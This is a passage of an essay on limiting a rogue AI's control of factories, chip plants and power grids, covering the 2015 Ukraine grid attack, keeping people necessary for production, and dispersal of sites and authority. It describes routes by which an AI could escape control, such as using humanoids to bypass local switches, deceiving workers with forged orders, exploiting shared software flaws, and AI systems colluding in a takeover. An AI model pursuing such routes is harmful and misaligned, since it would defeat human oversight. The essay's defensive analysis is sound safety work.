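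A machine's physical form is the most dependable limit on how a rogue AI could use it, since a message can't add an arm. A fixed work area limits what the machine can reach. How easily an AI could redirect a machine also depends on its controls. Some machines run programs that anyone with network access can replace, some accept a new program only through a cable, and some have no program because cams, gears or simple electrical switches set their movements.

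A limit built into the hardware holds no matter what the program does. A mechanical stop prevents a joint from turning past a certain angle, and a small motor can't lift a heavy load. A speed limit set in software works only until someone changes the software. A local key or switch can prevent a machine from accepting new instructions unless a person is standing beside it. The switch has to break the circuit physically, because an AI that has rewritten the controller can ignore a signal sent to it.

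| Property | Welding arm | Conveyor line | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical form | Can follow almost any path within reach, but needs a new tool to do anything except weld | Moves goods along one route | Can grip, carry and use tools made for people |
| Work area | A few metres around its base | The length of the line | Almost anywhere a person can go, as long as it can recharge |
| Remote changes to controls | Can learn a new path over the network if its controller has a connection | Little to change except start, stop and speed | Software determines nearly everything it does |
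| Hardwired limits | Mechanical stops can narrow its movements without harming its normal work | Motor and gearing limit load and speed | Weak motors limit force, but tight limits would spoil its usefulness |
| Local key or switch | Practical, since technicians work nearby | Practical, though there is little to protect | Possible, but the robot may be far from anyone who could check it |

The conveyor line is hard to redirect by almost every measure, and the humanoid is easy. How hard the arm is to redirect depends on its owner's choices. Robots were once rigidly built for one activity, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived* (2026), but owners can now often reassign them by changing some code. Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, had robots that fitted the "home" button to older models and later switched them to installing microchips. Arms that used to move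 along three axes now typically have six. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in operation in 2024, and many of those that look specialised may do so mainly because of their current program and the tool on the end of the arm.

An owner who wanted to make a robot arm harder to convert to other uses could order one with fewer joints, fit mechanical stops, or require someone to operate a switch on site before the program can be changed. All of these make the arm less flexible. The switch restricts the owner least, because a technician can still go and reprogram the arm, but it is also the weakest protection if that technician is following an AI's instructions.

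Putting humanoids in the same building weakens such switches further. A remote AI can't turn a key on a welding cell, but it could command a humanoid to turn it, or to open the cabinet and rewire the circuit. Alt and colleagues make the related point that robots with access to their own hardware might physically remove the mechanisms meant to restrain them. Adding two humanoids to a plant with 200 fixed machines could therefore make the plant much easier to redirect.

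### Designing for hijacked controls

Engineers who work on power and water systems already design equipment on the assumption that someone may take over its controls. *Engineering-In Cybersecurity* (Wright and Sachs, 2023) describes cyber-informed engineering, a method developed by the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The design team starts by asking which functions would cause a catastrophe if they went wrong, instead of leaving security to computer specialists at the end of the project. The team then looks for places where a false command or data could trigger that catastrophe, and changes the design.

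The method ranks possible changes in an order borrowed from workplace safety. Take a pump that could burst a pipe if an attacker ran it at full power. The best solution is to eliminate the danger, perhaps by removing the pump's digital controls. If that isn't practical, the designers could substitute a pump too weak to burst the pipe. The third choice is an engineered control such as a relief valve, which opens at a set pressure regardless of software commands. The fourth is a rule telling operators to watch the gauge, which is cheaper but less effective. The last is equipment that only shields people from the burst. Wright and Sachs add that a manual override must not depend on a digital mechanism, because the attack that makes the override necessary could also disable it.

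Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report that accompanies a database of engineered controls, distinguishes these controls from ordinary cybersecurity, which defends the digital layer. An engineered control limits what can physically happen after that defence has failed. Wright and Sachs report that designers have already used cyber-informed engineering on advanced nuclear reactors and water systems.

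Cyber-informed engineering would need some adapting for a rogue AI. The method keeps a process safe, but a safe process can still serve the wrong purpose. The relief valve would stop an AI from bursting the pipe but not from pumping a different chemical. To make a plant hard to convert, designers would have to list what else it could produce as well as how it could fail, and apply the same hierarchy to that list.

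### How Ukraine restored its grid by hand

The best-known case of people taking physical control back from an attacker began on 23 December 2015, when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC) and the security training institute SANS, reconstructs the attack. The attackers sent infected Office documents to staff, stole passwords, and probably spent six months or more studying the networks. Then they used the companies' own control software to open circuit breakers with what looked like ordinary commands, so no malicious program directly caused the blackout.

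To prevent a quick recovery, the attackers also wiped computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so dispatchers couldn't close the breakers remotely even from a clean machine. But the breakers still had manual controls. Field crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. Every customer had power again within three to six hours. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the outage began at about 3:35 p.m. and ended by 6:56 p.m.

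The early count of 80,000 affected customers still circulates, but it covered only Kyivoblenergo. E-ISAC and SANS count at least 27 affected substations across all three companies and suspect the true number was higher. It must have been if Kyivoblenergo's own count of 30 is right. A US government alert from February 2016, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, found that all three companies were still operating under constraints two months after the attack.

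A circuit breaker is among the closest things in a power grid to a fixed-function machine, since it can only open or close. With full command of the software, the attackers could sabotage the grid by opening breakers and causing a blackout, but they couldn't convert the breakers to another use. The manual controls helped afterwards by letting people regain command without first repairing the computers.

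The response was fast partly because the problem was obvious. A rogue AI that was quietly converting a factory would avoid causing a blackout, so the months that the hackers spent inside the networks are a better guide to how long it might go unnoticed. The response also depended on staffing. SANS warned that utilities with more automation might be unable to restore large areas manually, and manual switches are of little use once the people who know how to operate them have retired.

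After the attack, CISA urged companies to prepare for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", which is close to planning for a rogue AI. It also recommended data diodes, which are links whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A factory could use one to send performance data to an outside AI without giving the AI a way to send commands back. CISA preferred this to a "read only" setting in software, which an intruder may be able to change.

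### What the United States did next

The attack also helped inspire the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which American senators introduced in June 2016 and again in 2017 and 2019. In *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources argued that the attack could have been worse, and noted that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. Congress included the measure in a defence act that became law on 20 December 2019.

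The law created a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories, which were to work with volunteer energy companies and evaluate ways of isolating the most critical control systems, including analog and nondigital controls, purpose-built controls and physical controls. The law also called for a working group to draw up a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the Department of Energy published in June 2022. It authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group and reports. It gave no agency new regulatory powers, so it is better evidence of official interest in such designs than of their adoption.

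Some of that interest came from Michael Assante of SANS, who helped to analyse the Ukrainian attack. In 2015, he and two colleagues had already argued for returning some vital grid equipment to simpler controls. E&E News relates their story of "Fred", an operator from an earlier generation who slept at the substation with his dog and changed a setting when someone told him to. The three suggested that utilities hire some Freds again, or build controls that could do the same job with no outside connection.

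Others told E&E News that this would be hard or unwise. Marty Edwards, who led the government's response team for industrial control systems, said manual operation is easier in one small region than across several states. Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, called manual controls "a step backward" if they came at the expense of better digital defences. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, a retrospective by the industrial security company Dragos, found that monitoring had improved a good deal but the basic design had not changed. Substations still allow remote access because dispatchers need it to run the grid.

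### Advanced factories without humanoids

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that an economy of very capable AI will still rely on specialised machines rather than run on humanoids. The essay is about how production will develop and doesn't discuss rogue AI. Humanoids may suit places built for people, Drexler argues, but they are costly, clumsy and slow for mass production. A single robotic hand cost €110,000 in 2022. Most movements in a modern factory already come from simpler machines that nobody calls robots.

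Drexler's illustration is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A factory could buy 1,000 general-purpose robots and have each one make whole products, or it could line up 1,000 simple devices that each perform one motion and pass the product along. Suppose a robot costs *C* and takes time *t* per motion, while a simple device costs a hundredth as much and works ten times as fast. The robots together finish one product in every interval *t*, at a cost of 1,000*C*. The chain finishes ten in the same interval and costs 10*C*. The chain's advantage in output per unit of cost is

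$$\frac{(10/t)\,/\,(10C)}{(1/t)\,/\,(1000C)} = 1000.$$

The prices and speeds are assumptions, and the result holds only if the factory makes enough identical products to keep the chain busy. A factory that makes many versions of a product in small batches has more use for flexible robots. The Economist describes a Siemens plant in Amberg, Germany, that uses robotic arms to help make 1,500 variants of machine controllers. But for goods that people buy by the million, the machines that are hardest to redirect may also be the cheapest to run. If so, manufacturers would choose the specialised machines that Vermeer and colleagues prefer without being asked.

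Drexler thinks long chains of single-purpose devices are less common than they could be because engineers have to design every device. AI would remove that bottleneck by designing the devices together with the product, and computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers would make the devices' parts. But this would also make slow conversion a less reliable safeguard, because an AI that can design a thousand-device line for kettles can design another for drone motors. Drexler expects the same advances to allow rapid production of new weapons.

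### Narrow machines that take orders from a general AI

Specialised machines may offer little protection if one general AI plans the work of all of them. The Economist reports that Siemens's chief technologist expects AI to become the "brains" of factories, with human oversight. Vermeer and colleagues would keep AGI out of robot controllers, but a narrow controller that follows its orders will also follow those of an AGI one level above it. In Ukraine, very simple circuit breakers opened on command from whoever controlled the software.

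Narrow machines constrain a planner much more if they specialise in a product than if they specialise in an operation. However clever it was, a planner controlling a pasta factory would need other equipment to make anything very different from pasta, though it could still ruin the pasta or stop production. In a machine shop, each machine may perform a single operation, such as cutting, drilling or bending, but together they can make parts for a plough or a missile. Drexler's machine tools and 3D printers specialise in operations, so a rogue planner would probably begin with them, and local control over them would be most valuable.

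For example, a machine tool could store a list of approved designs and refuse any other until someone on site turned a key to add it. A planner could then schedule work, order materials and adjust production, but could not introduce a new product by itself. It might still get a dangerous part approved by describing it as harmless, or by dividing it into pieces that each looked harmless. The key gives people a chance to notice a conversion, but they would still need to know enough about the designs to recognise one.

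Someone also has to assemble new production lines. Drexler counts assembling unique parts into specialised machinery among the hardest tasks to automate, and among the least important for costs, because it happens rarely and outside daily production. Leaving this job to people would therefore cost an ordinary factory little, and a planner could design a new line but couldn't build it without their help. This would change in an industrial explosion, when building new production lines would be a large part of the economy. Drexler expects that if production had to grow that much, manufacturers would mass-produce the production machines too.

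## Keeping people necessary at key steps of production

Besides assembling new production lines, people in factories replace worn parts, clear jams and work out why a machine is behaving oddly. The proposal is to keep some of this work dependent on willing people, in both chip plants and power stations, even once robots can do the rest. A seized plant would then stop if those people refused to work. An AI would need the repair crew's help every time something broke, whereas it could steal a password once and use it for years.

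Most writing on the subject describes how AI already depends on people. AI Impacts offers this dependence as a reason for an AI to hesitate before killing everyone. The blogger dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, argues that even a superintelligence would rely on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years, so the two sides should make a deal. Vermeer and colleagues come closer to designing the dependence by suggesting a ban on unmanned production of hazardous materials.

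### Dependence by accident and by design

Production now depends on people mostly by accident, because robots are clumsy and nobody has written down much of what skilled workers know. TSMC and Samsung use the same ASML machines, but dnhkng estimates that over 90% of TSMC's chips on one advanced process worked in 2025, against about half of Samsung's, and attributes the gap to years of unrecorded experience. The figures are rough. A gap that size could ruin a company, but it would matter less to a rogue AI, which doesn't have to make a profit. A plant where 50% of chips work can match the output of one where 90% work by using 1.8 times as many silicon wafers.

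When production depends on people only by accident, that dependence also weakens over time. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 describes the PAS 5500, a family of lithography machines from the early 1990s that chipmakers still use, although the engineers who know it best are retiring. To keep the machines running until at least 2035, ASML is recovering old documents, reverse-engineering parts and redesigning electronics. People are doing this work now, but a capable AI with access to the machines could do much of it.

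If production were deliberately designed to depend on people, that dependence would remain after any accidental dependence had gone. A plant could require someone to authorise each new production run by hand, or impose a two-person rule, under which nobody can authorise a run alone. Its owner could also leave a step unautomated, for instance by having technicians change a filter every week instead of installing a robot to do it.

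Requiring human authorisation is cheap, but the process doesn't physically need it, so a humanoid robot could bypass it as easily as it could bypass a local key. Leaving a step unautomated is a stronger obstacle, because the AI would have to build, install and test equipment to do the job. If a filter that people normally maintain clogs after a week without them, and a robot to replace them takes four months to get working, the plant stands idle for most of that time. The delay would be much shorter if another plant already used such a robot, so a rule against automating the step would have to cover the whole industry.

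### Cotra and Lee on how long AI will need people

The longer AI needs people anyway, the less need there is to design production steps that require them. Cotra thinks AI will probably be able to sustain itself within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee's main reason is that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed ready to appear everywhere but still haven't. A useful humanoid robot has to be dexterous, cheap, durable and easy to repair. Once a prototype can do everything a human body can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion of them. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case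 better AI could quickly make existing designs useful.

Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many robots an AI population would need. Suppose manufacturers make 10,000 humanoids this year, a figure Cotra uses, and double production every year. After ten years they will have made about 10 million, which is consistent with Cotra's view that millions of robots could sustain the AI population. Total production wouldn't pass Lee's figure of 100 million until the fourteenth year.

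Lee also asks what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could relearn the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

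The thought experiment is most persuasive about an AI that has never worked in a chip plant. To preserve the dependence on people, an owner could keep some settings out of the records that AI systems learn from, but would then risk losing those settings whenever an expert resigned.

Cotra also asks about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand or so people with no special skills sustain an AI population by following instructions through earpieces while cameras show the AI what they see. Cotra and Lee both expect something like this well before full self-sufficiency. Lee thinks it could be possible a decade or more earlier, though he doubts people would put up with it. He also thinks it would take tens of millions of workers, because people would still have to work in mines and forests, climb telephone poles and pull cables through crawl spaces. Even if robots did 99% of each job, someone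 would have to be on site, at a mine in Chile for example, to do the rest.

If Lee is right, people will stay necessary for decades without anyone paying to keep them so, and the main task is to ensure they can refuse to work. If Cotra is right, AI's accidental dependence on people could end within a decade, and people would be needed only at steps where they had deliberately kept themselves necessary. The earpieces are a problem on either view, because they would make experts replaceable before robots could replace human hands. Cotra worries most about the point at which an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, because a few defectors or coerced workers could then be enough.

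### Servicing a lithography machine

The machines that print the finest features on chips are an example of this dependence. They use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and cost more than €200 million each, and only ASML makes them.

Bootsma's 2024 thesis, *Applied Design Research of the Operator-Machine Interaction of ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, identifies four groups who use the machines' control consoles: installation engineers, service engineers, upgrade engineers and the chipmaker's own operators. Service engineers do scheduled maintenance and repair breakdowns, and they need the console for almost all of their tasks. In an Arizona team described in ASML's *Our business strategy*, first-line engineers work on the machine while a second-line specialist studies its data and directs them. Shifts run around the clock, and the local staff resolve about 95% of problems without calling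 on the company's regional network.

ASML's *Customer Support* lists more than 10,000 support engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines of all kinds, or about two per machine. EUV machines are a small share of these machines, and presumably only some of the engineers can repair them. Chipmakers such as TSMC also do some routine maintenance themselves, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

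A large workforce doesn't guarantee that a refusal would succeed. If *M* people can do a job and an AI needs *N* of them, the share who must refuse is

$$r > 1 - \frac{N}{M}.$$

To keep all 5,000 machines running, an AI might need 8,000 of the 10,000 engineers, so a refusal by just over 20% would leave it with too few. To run 250 machines, it might need only 500 engineers, and more than 95% would have to refuse to stop it. If instructions through earpieces let a million people do the work, more than 99.95% would have to refuse. This simple calculation wrongly treats specialists as interchangeable, but it shows that a strike could cripple the industry and still leave a rogue AI with enough workers to run the plants it wanted.

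Without servicing, some EUV machines would fail within weeks. They make light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. SemiWiki reported that the part producing the drops lasted about 1,000 hours at the end of 2018, or six weeks of continuous running, and was expected to last 1,500 hours, or nine weeks, a year later. Newer parts may last longer. Spares would help only if someone could fit them. Replacing the mirror that collects the light took just over a day in 2019, according to WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019*, and ASML hoped to cut that to under eight hours. ASML can also shut EUV machines down remotely, people familiar with the matter told the Taipei Times.

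How long a whole plant would last is less certain. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would press allied countries to stop their companies from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the machines there to be unusable within a year of such a ban. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the plants would stop, because ASML's service engineers in China are mostly local and Chinese companies could still hire them "at a premium salary". Replacement parts would be harder to find, especially for lithography. American toolmakers already can't service these plants, which still produce advanced chips with Dutch and Japanese help. According to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026), the bill was still a proposal in August 2026, so nobody had yet seen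 what happens when that help stops too.

Even if every lithography machine stopped, a rogue AI could keep using the chips it already had. AI Impacts estimates that an AI chip works for five to seven years. If chips lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, half would still work three years after production ended. Refusing to service chipmaking equipment would therefore limit the AI's growth long before it threatened the AI's survival. People who repair power supplies and cooling systems could stop the AI sooner by refusing to work.

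### What automation would save

ASML's maintenance and upgrade business brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Chipmakers could save at most that much on their bills to ASML, and probably much less, since the figure includes parts and upgrades as well as labour.

Chipmakers would gain more from using robots to reduce downtime than from using them to save on engineers' pay. ASML says that a stopped machine can cost a chipmaker thousands of euros a minute. Suppose it costs €3,000 a minute, and each of the two engineers per machine costs €100,000 a year. Their combined annual pay would equal the cost of about 67 minutes of downtime, so a robot that prevented two hours of stoppages a year would save the owner more than dismissing both engineers would.

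An owner could install the robot and keep both engineers beside it at little cost, but a rogue AI could then do without them. To keep the engineers necessary, the owner would have to give up the robot or buy one that can't finish the job alone.

Lam Research, which makes equipment for etching chips, sells one machine of the second kind, a mobile robotic arm called Dextro that a technician operates. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* reports that Dextro fits consumable parts twice as accurately as a person does by hand, and Notebookcheck that it eliminates a 5% error rate in tightening bolts. Lee expects that specialised robots will commonly do 95 to 99% of a job and a person will do the rest. But if the robot takes over the skilled part, the technician becomes easier to replace.

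### Paying, forcing or deceiving the workers

A rogue AI with money could try to outbid everyone else for the workers it needed, as ChinaTalk expects Chinese chipmakers to do. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to win over people scattered across the world, which is much harder than persuading a small group. This argument is good for the whole supply chain, since ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers, but weaker for a single plant whose owner has stockpiled a year's worth of parts.

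Force also has limits as a way to control production. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2023 that an invasion would leave the company's factories unable to operate. A captor can make an engineer turn up for work but can't easily tell whether the engineer is holding back useful advice. That protection disappears once an AI supplies the knowledge through an earpiece and the worker does only the manual work.

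An AI could one day guide engineers through repairs remotely, much as ASML's specialists did when the pandemic stopped them from travelling in March 2020. Engineers at customers' plants wore headsets that showed the specialists what they saw. *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* (Wolff Zatezalo, 2020) reports that the first full repair took place on 20 March. An ASML manager said the specialists could pass on, during the work, many things that engineers learn from experience and a written procedure can't capture. Microsoft, which made the headsets, quotes ASML as saying that the alternative was days or weeks of downtime. The people wearing the headsets were trained engineers, so the episode doesn't show that a novice could do the job, and the manager saw less value in the method for planned and complex work.

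Deception is the hardest of these problems, because people can refuse to serve a rogue AI only if they know they are doing so. An engineer repairing a lithography machine can't tell from the machine who will end up with the chips. ASML already has a system of AI agents that updates more than 90,000 work instructions for about 15,000 engineers. The company says its engineers check what AI tells them against physical rules. Those checks would catch a wrong pressure setting, but they wouldn't show that the chips were going to the wrong customer.

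A two-person rule helps only if the two people have different sources of information. Suppose a forged order has a 10% chance of fooling each of them. If they judge it independently, it fools both 1% of the time. If they read the same screen and trust the same software, it could fool both close to 10% of the time. One of them would need to check the order in a way the AI doesn't control, perhaps by visiting the customer.

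Workers who suspect something is wrong also need the legal right to stop work. *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike* (Nam, 2026) reports that about 400 workers at the South Korean drug manufacturer began a partial strike in November 2026, but a court ruling required key production to continue at normal levels. There are good reasons for such rulings, but a rogue AI acting through a company's lawful managers could ask for a similar order.

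### Leverage as a reason to automate

Workers who can stop a chip plant can also demand a larger share of its profits. In 2026, Samsung Electronics agreed to a pay deal that gave some chip workers up to 100 times as much as its smartphone staff. About 18,000 members then left the union that had negotiated it, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Later that month, Samsung was aiming for unmanned chip plants by 2030. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) presents the plan as the company's answer to the dispute.

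Workers who could stop a rogue AI by refusing to work could use the same power against their employer. This is a problem for the whole strategy, because the more effective their refusal would be, the more their employer gains by making it impossible. Planned Obsolescence predicts that AI companies will add to this pressure by buying into any part of their supply chain that is slow to automate. Keeping people at a step that robots could do faster would therefore probably require a law or an industry-wide agreement.

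### Practising without AI

People can also become dependent on AI. If an AI diagnoses every fault and chooses every setting at a power station, the staff may forget how to run it themselves. They could still walk out, but that would cut off their own electricity, and an AI could count on their reluctance to do it. In Ukraine, crews ended the blackout within hours because they still knew how to use the manual controls.

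Regular drills could preserve that ability. Staff would switch off the AI for perhaps 72 hours and keep the essential parts of the plant running with ordinary instruments and written procedures. Managers would decide beforehand who may order the switch-off and which warning signs justify it, so that an operator who saw them wouldn't have to wait for permission. Managers would also record how long staff took to stabilize the plant, how much output fell and how many mistakes staff made. If a crew expected to need 30 minutes but took six hours, they would find this out while the AI was still available to help. When the AI was switched back on, it could be limited to giving advice at first, so that people could compare its choices with their own.

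A chip plant might require its engineers to diagnose a fault using a saved copy of the work instructions and no help from AI. This would maintain their expertise, making them harder to replace with novices who follow an AI's instructions through earpieces. Engineers who know how a plant normally runs are also more likely to question a strange order.

Drills like these, in which people try to manage without AI, can't establish whether AI could manage without people. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain that produces and powers AI, count the people needed at each step and track the numbers over time. She expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the last few humans are. A company could find out by running a plant with no staff for a week, but that would also give the AI practice. AI Impacts takes comfort in the idea that people would notice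 an AI rehearsing chip manufacture on its own. But they would see no reason for alarm if the rehearsal were part of the company's plan for an unmanned plant.

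## The case for dispersing sites and authority

A rogue AI that captured an unmanned chip plant would still need electricity, as well as robots and data centres to put the chips in. Dispersal would force it to capture each of these separately.

### Territory, authority and software

Dispersal can mean three things. A company can spread its plants across different locations. A society can put them under different governments and owners, so that capturing one chain of command doesn't give an attacker control of the rest. Operators can run them on different software, so that a flaw in one program doesn't expose every plant to attack.

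Distance protects sites well against bombs and floods but poorly against an AI. Suppose a company has ten robot factories on four continents that all take instructions from one scheduling system. A bomber would have to attack each factory separately, but a rogue AI might need only one password to control all ten. If the factories instead stood on one industrial estate, each with its own owner and control system, one large bomb could destroy them all, but the AI would have to break in ten times. Distance does lengthen conversion time, because an AI that wanted to combine the output of several sites would have to move machines and materials by road or rail, where people could notice and delay them.

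Separate owners multiply an attacker's work without always stopping the attack, as the blackout at three Ukrainian electricity companies showed.

### Buterin's case for local defence

The best-known argument for dispersed authority is about defending people and involves factories only indirectly. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. For example, the scenario includes engineered pathogens, but Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by 3 and a modest boost to people's immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with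 factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put lamps and filters in people's buildings.

Such defences can save more than a few hobbyists only if three conditions hold. First, local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them. Second, the leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once. Third, it does not dominate the world's information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

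Buterin thinks the condition about local authority could go either way. Some police forces are local and others answer to a national command, and governments will have to reorganise physical security for AI in any case. They could all come to depend on one contractor, such as the software company Palantir, or they could combine open-source technology with locally developed systems. Buterin is more hopeful about defending against hacking than most security experts are, because once everyone has bug-finding AI, developers can fix flaws before releasing their software. Buterin would counter persuasion by giving people their own AI systems to check what a more capable AI tells them, starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most. Kokotajlo doubts that these systems would exist in time, since no company in AI 2027 has a rival system that is both nearly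 as capable and trustworthy.

Local defences could be useful without stopping an attack completely. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. This fits Thompson's picture of a secure ruler who prefers to go on taxing.

Local authority over industry would let someone other than a plant's owner or the national government stop the plant's conversion. A region with its own inspectors and control of its own power lines could close a factory even after an AI had won over the national government. The AI in AI 2027 would have had a harder time expanding if it had needed the consent of 50 regional governments, each taking advice from a different source.

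### A flaw that ten sites share

Whether an AI could break every defence at once depends on how separate the defences really are. Suppose it attacks ten sites and has a 50% chance of taking each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, all ten fall about 0.1% of the time. Now add a 20% chance that the sites share some flaw, perhaps in an update system from the same supplier, that hands over all of them together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If *c* is the chance of the shared flaw, *p* the chance of taking one site without it and *n* the number of sites, the chance of losing everything is

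$$c + (1-c)\,p^{n} = 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{10} \approx 0.2.$$

The shared flaw makes total loss about 200 times as likely. Building another ten sites with the same software would barely help, because the 20% would remain. Using different software would do more. If five sites ran one program and five ran another, and each program had its own separate 20% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of losing all ten would fall to about 5%:

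$$(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5^{5})^{2} \approx 0.05.$$

But the chance that at least one of the programs had such a flaw would rise from 20% to 36%. Using different programs makes an AI less likely to gain control of every site but more likely to gain control of some through a single flaw. This is worthwhile only if controlling half the sites would be of limited use to the AI.

Separate owners also tend to share suppliers. In *Who owns the world's compute?*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies rely mainly on Nvidia chips, except for Google, which gets around three quarters of its AI computing power from chips it designed itself. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware could therefore affect most of these companies at once.

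The AI systems that guard the sites may share faults too. Commenting on Kokotajlo's LessWrong repost of Buterin's essay, Abram Demski argued that even hundreds of leading AI companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. He pointed out that contaminated training data has already made one company's AI act like another's. Ten towns could buy protection from ten companies and still get systems with the same weakness or the same wrong goals.

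### Half the sites against a national army

Even if the sites shared no flaw, the AI in the example would take five of the ten on average. Dispersal helps only if five sites aren't enough for the AI's purposes, or if the people who hold the other five can act against it.

Kokotajlo accepts that local defences might prevent a sudden and total defeat but doubts they could win the war that followed. Even with a power grid that no AI could hack, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones that the AI had built with the factories of both the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher, makes a similar point about dispersal inside one country, arguing that American police forces with their own AI systems would probably be no match for a national army run by another AI.

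Finnveden suggested dividing the army itself, with different units running on AI systems from different companies. A government might want several suppliers anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could arrange its military build-up to survive betrayal by one company's AI, but expected it to reject this because of the cost.

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AI systems six months behind the leader would lose. Davidson thought six months might not matter much when physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. That depends heavily on the growth rate. If robot stocks double every year, a country that follows the same path six months late has about 70% as many robots as the leader. If they double every two months, it has one-eighth as many. Davidson's reply is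 therefore fairly strong for the early robot economy that Forethought describes, but weak for a much faster one. It also doesn't address Kokotajlo's worry that the leading AI would think of a strategy the defenders had missed.

### Whether the AI systems would side with each other

Dividing authority among several AI systems works only if they don't collude. Finnveden called collusion the more fundamental problem, since even systems with entirely separate histories might all be misaligned, overthrow humanity together and share what they gain.

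Davidson asked why AIs planning a coup would rather deal with each other than with people, since any one faction could inform on the rest. A commenter, GideonF, suggested that an AI expecting a third of the future from a three-way conspiracy might prefer to help people defeat the other two in return for 80%. Davidson added that people can back their promises with legal institutions they mean to keep, whereas an AI planning a coup is already lying and breaking the law. Its partners therefore have little reason to trust it, which is also why revolutionaries often turn on one another.

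Finnveden favoured offering deals but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. Finnveden thought people were less than 50% likely to credibly promise AI systems a large share of all future resources, even if that would avert a takeover, and considered giving up that share a serious loss in itself. An AI that gained little from each additional resource might settle for much less. The conspirators might not need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, rejected deals altogether, arguing that people couldn't enforce an agreement with a superintelligence and that any tool it gave them for checking its good faith would contain a hidden fault.

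Ruthenis's objection is hard to answer where people depend on an AI's future conduct, but it is weaker where an AI gives them a tip they can check. If one AI reports that a factory is secretly making drone parts, inspectors can go and look without having to trust the informant. Rival AI systems might therefore be worth having as informants even if they were hopeless as allies, because tips help people notice a conversion sooner. Davidson conceded that conspirators might choose plots too complicated for an informer to explain, but that is harder to do with a physical conversion, which leaves machinery for inspectors to find.

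### What dispersal did for German industry

Germany dispersed its factories under Allied bombing during the Second World War. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), whose investigators visited several hundred German plants, cities and areas, found that dispersal at first cut output. Deliveries of the Me-109, the standard single-engine fighter, fell from 725 in July 1943 to 357 in December. Bombing, bad weather and the disruption from splitting up and moving the plants all contributed.

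The benefit came the following year. After heavy raids in February 1944, a special staff divided aircraft production into small units that the Survey judged "comparatively immune from attack". *War against the Center* (2001), by the historian Peter Galison, describes hundreds of sites, many in forest clearings. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942. Dispersal doesn't explain the whole increase, because the industry also had spare capacity and its machine tools survived raids that wrecked the buildings around them. The Survey couldn't establish what happened to many of the planes, and acknowledged that some might have existed only in inflated figures.

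Germany had dispersed its aircraft factories, but it made most of its aviation fuel in a small number of synthetic oil plants that were too large and complex to break up easily. Their output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 in September 1944, although as many as 350,000 men worked on repairing and dispersing them. The army lost tanks because they ran out of petrol, and pilots went without training. Power stations were a similar weakness. Galison relates that German planners feared the Allies would discover how vulnerable the stations were, but the Allies dropped only 0.5% of their bombs on the electrical industry.

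Japan dispersed its aircraft factories later. Its forces wanted more aircraft at once, so manufacturers put off moving until bombing forced them to, and by then the tunnels, railway spurs and power connections weren't ready. Output of aircraft engines was already falling for lack of special steels, and according to the Survey's report on Japan, the hasty dispersal made it fall precipitously.

### American dispersal in peacetime

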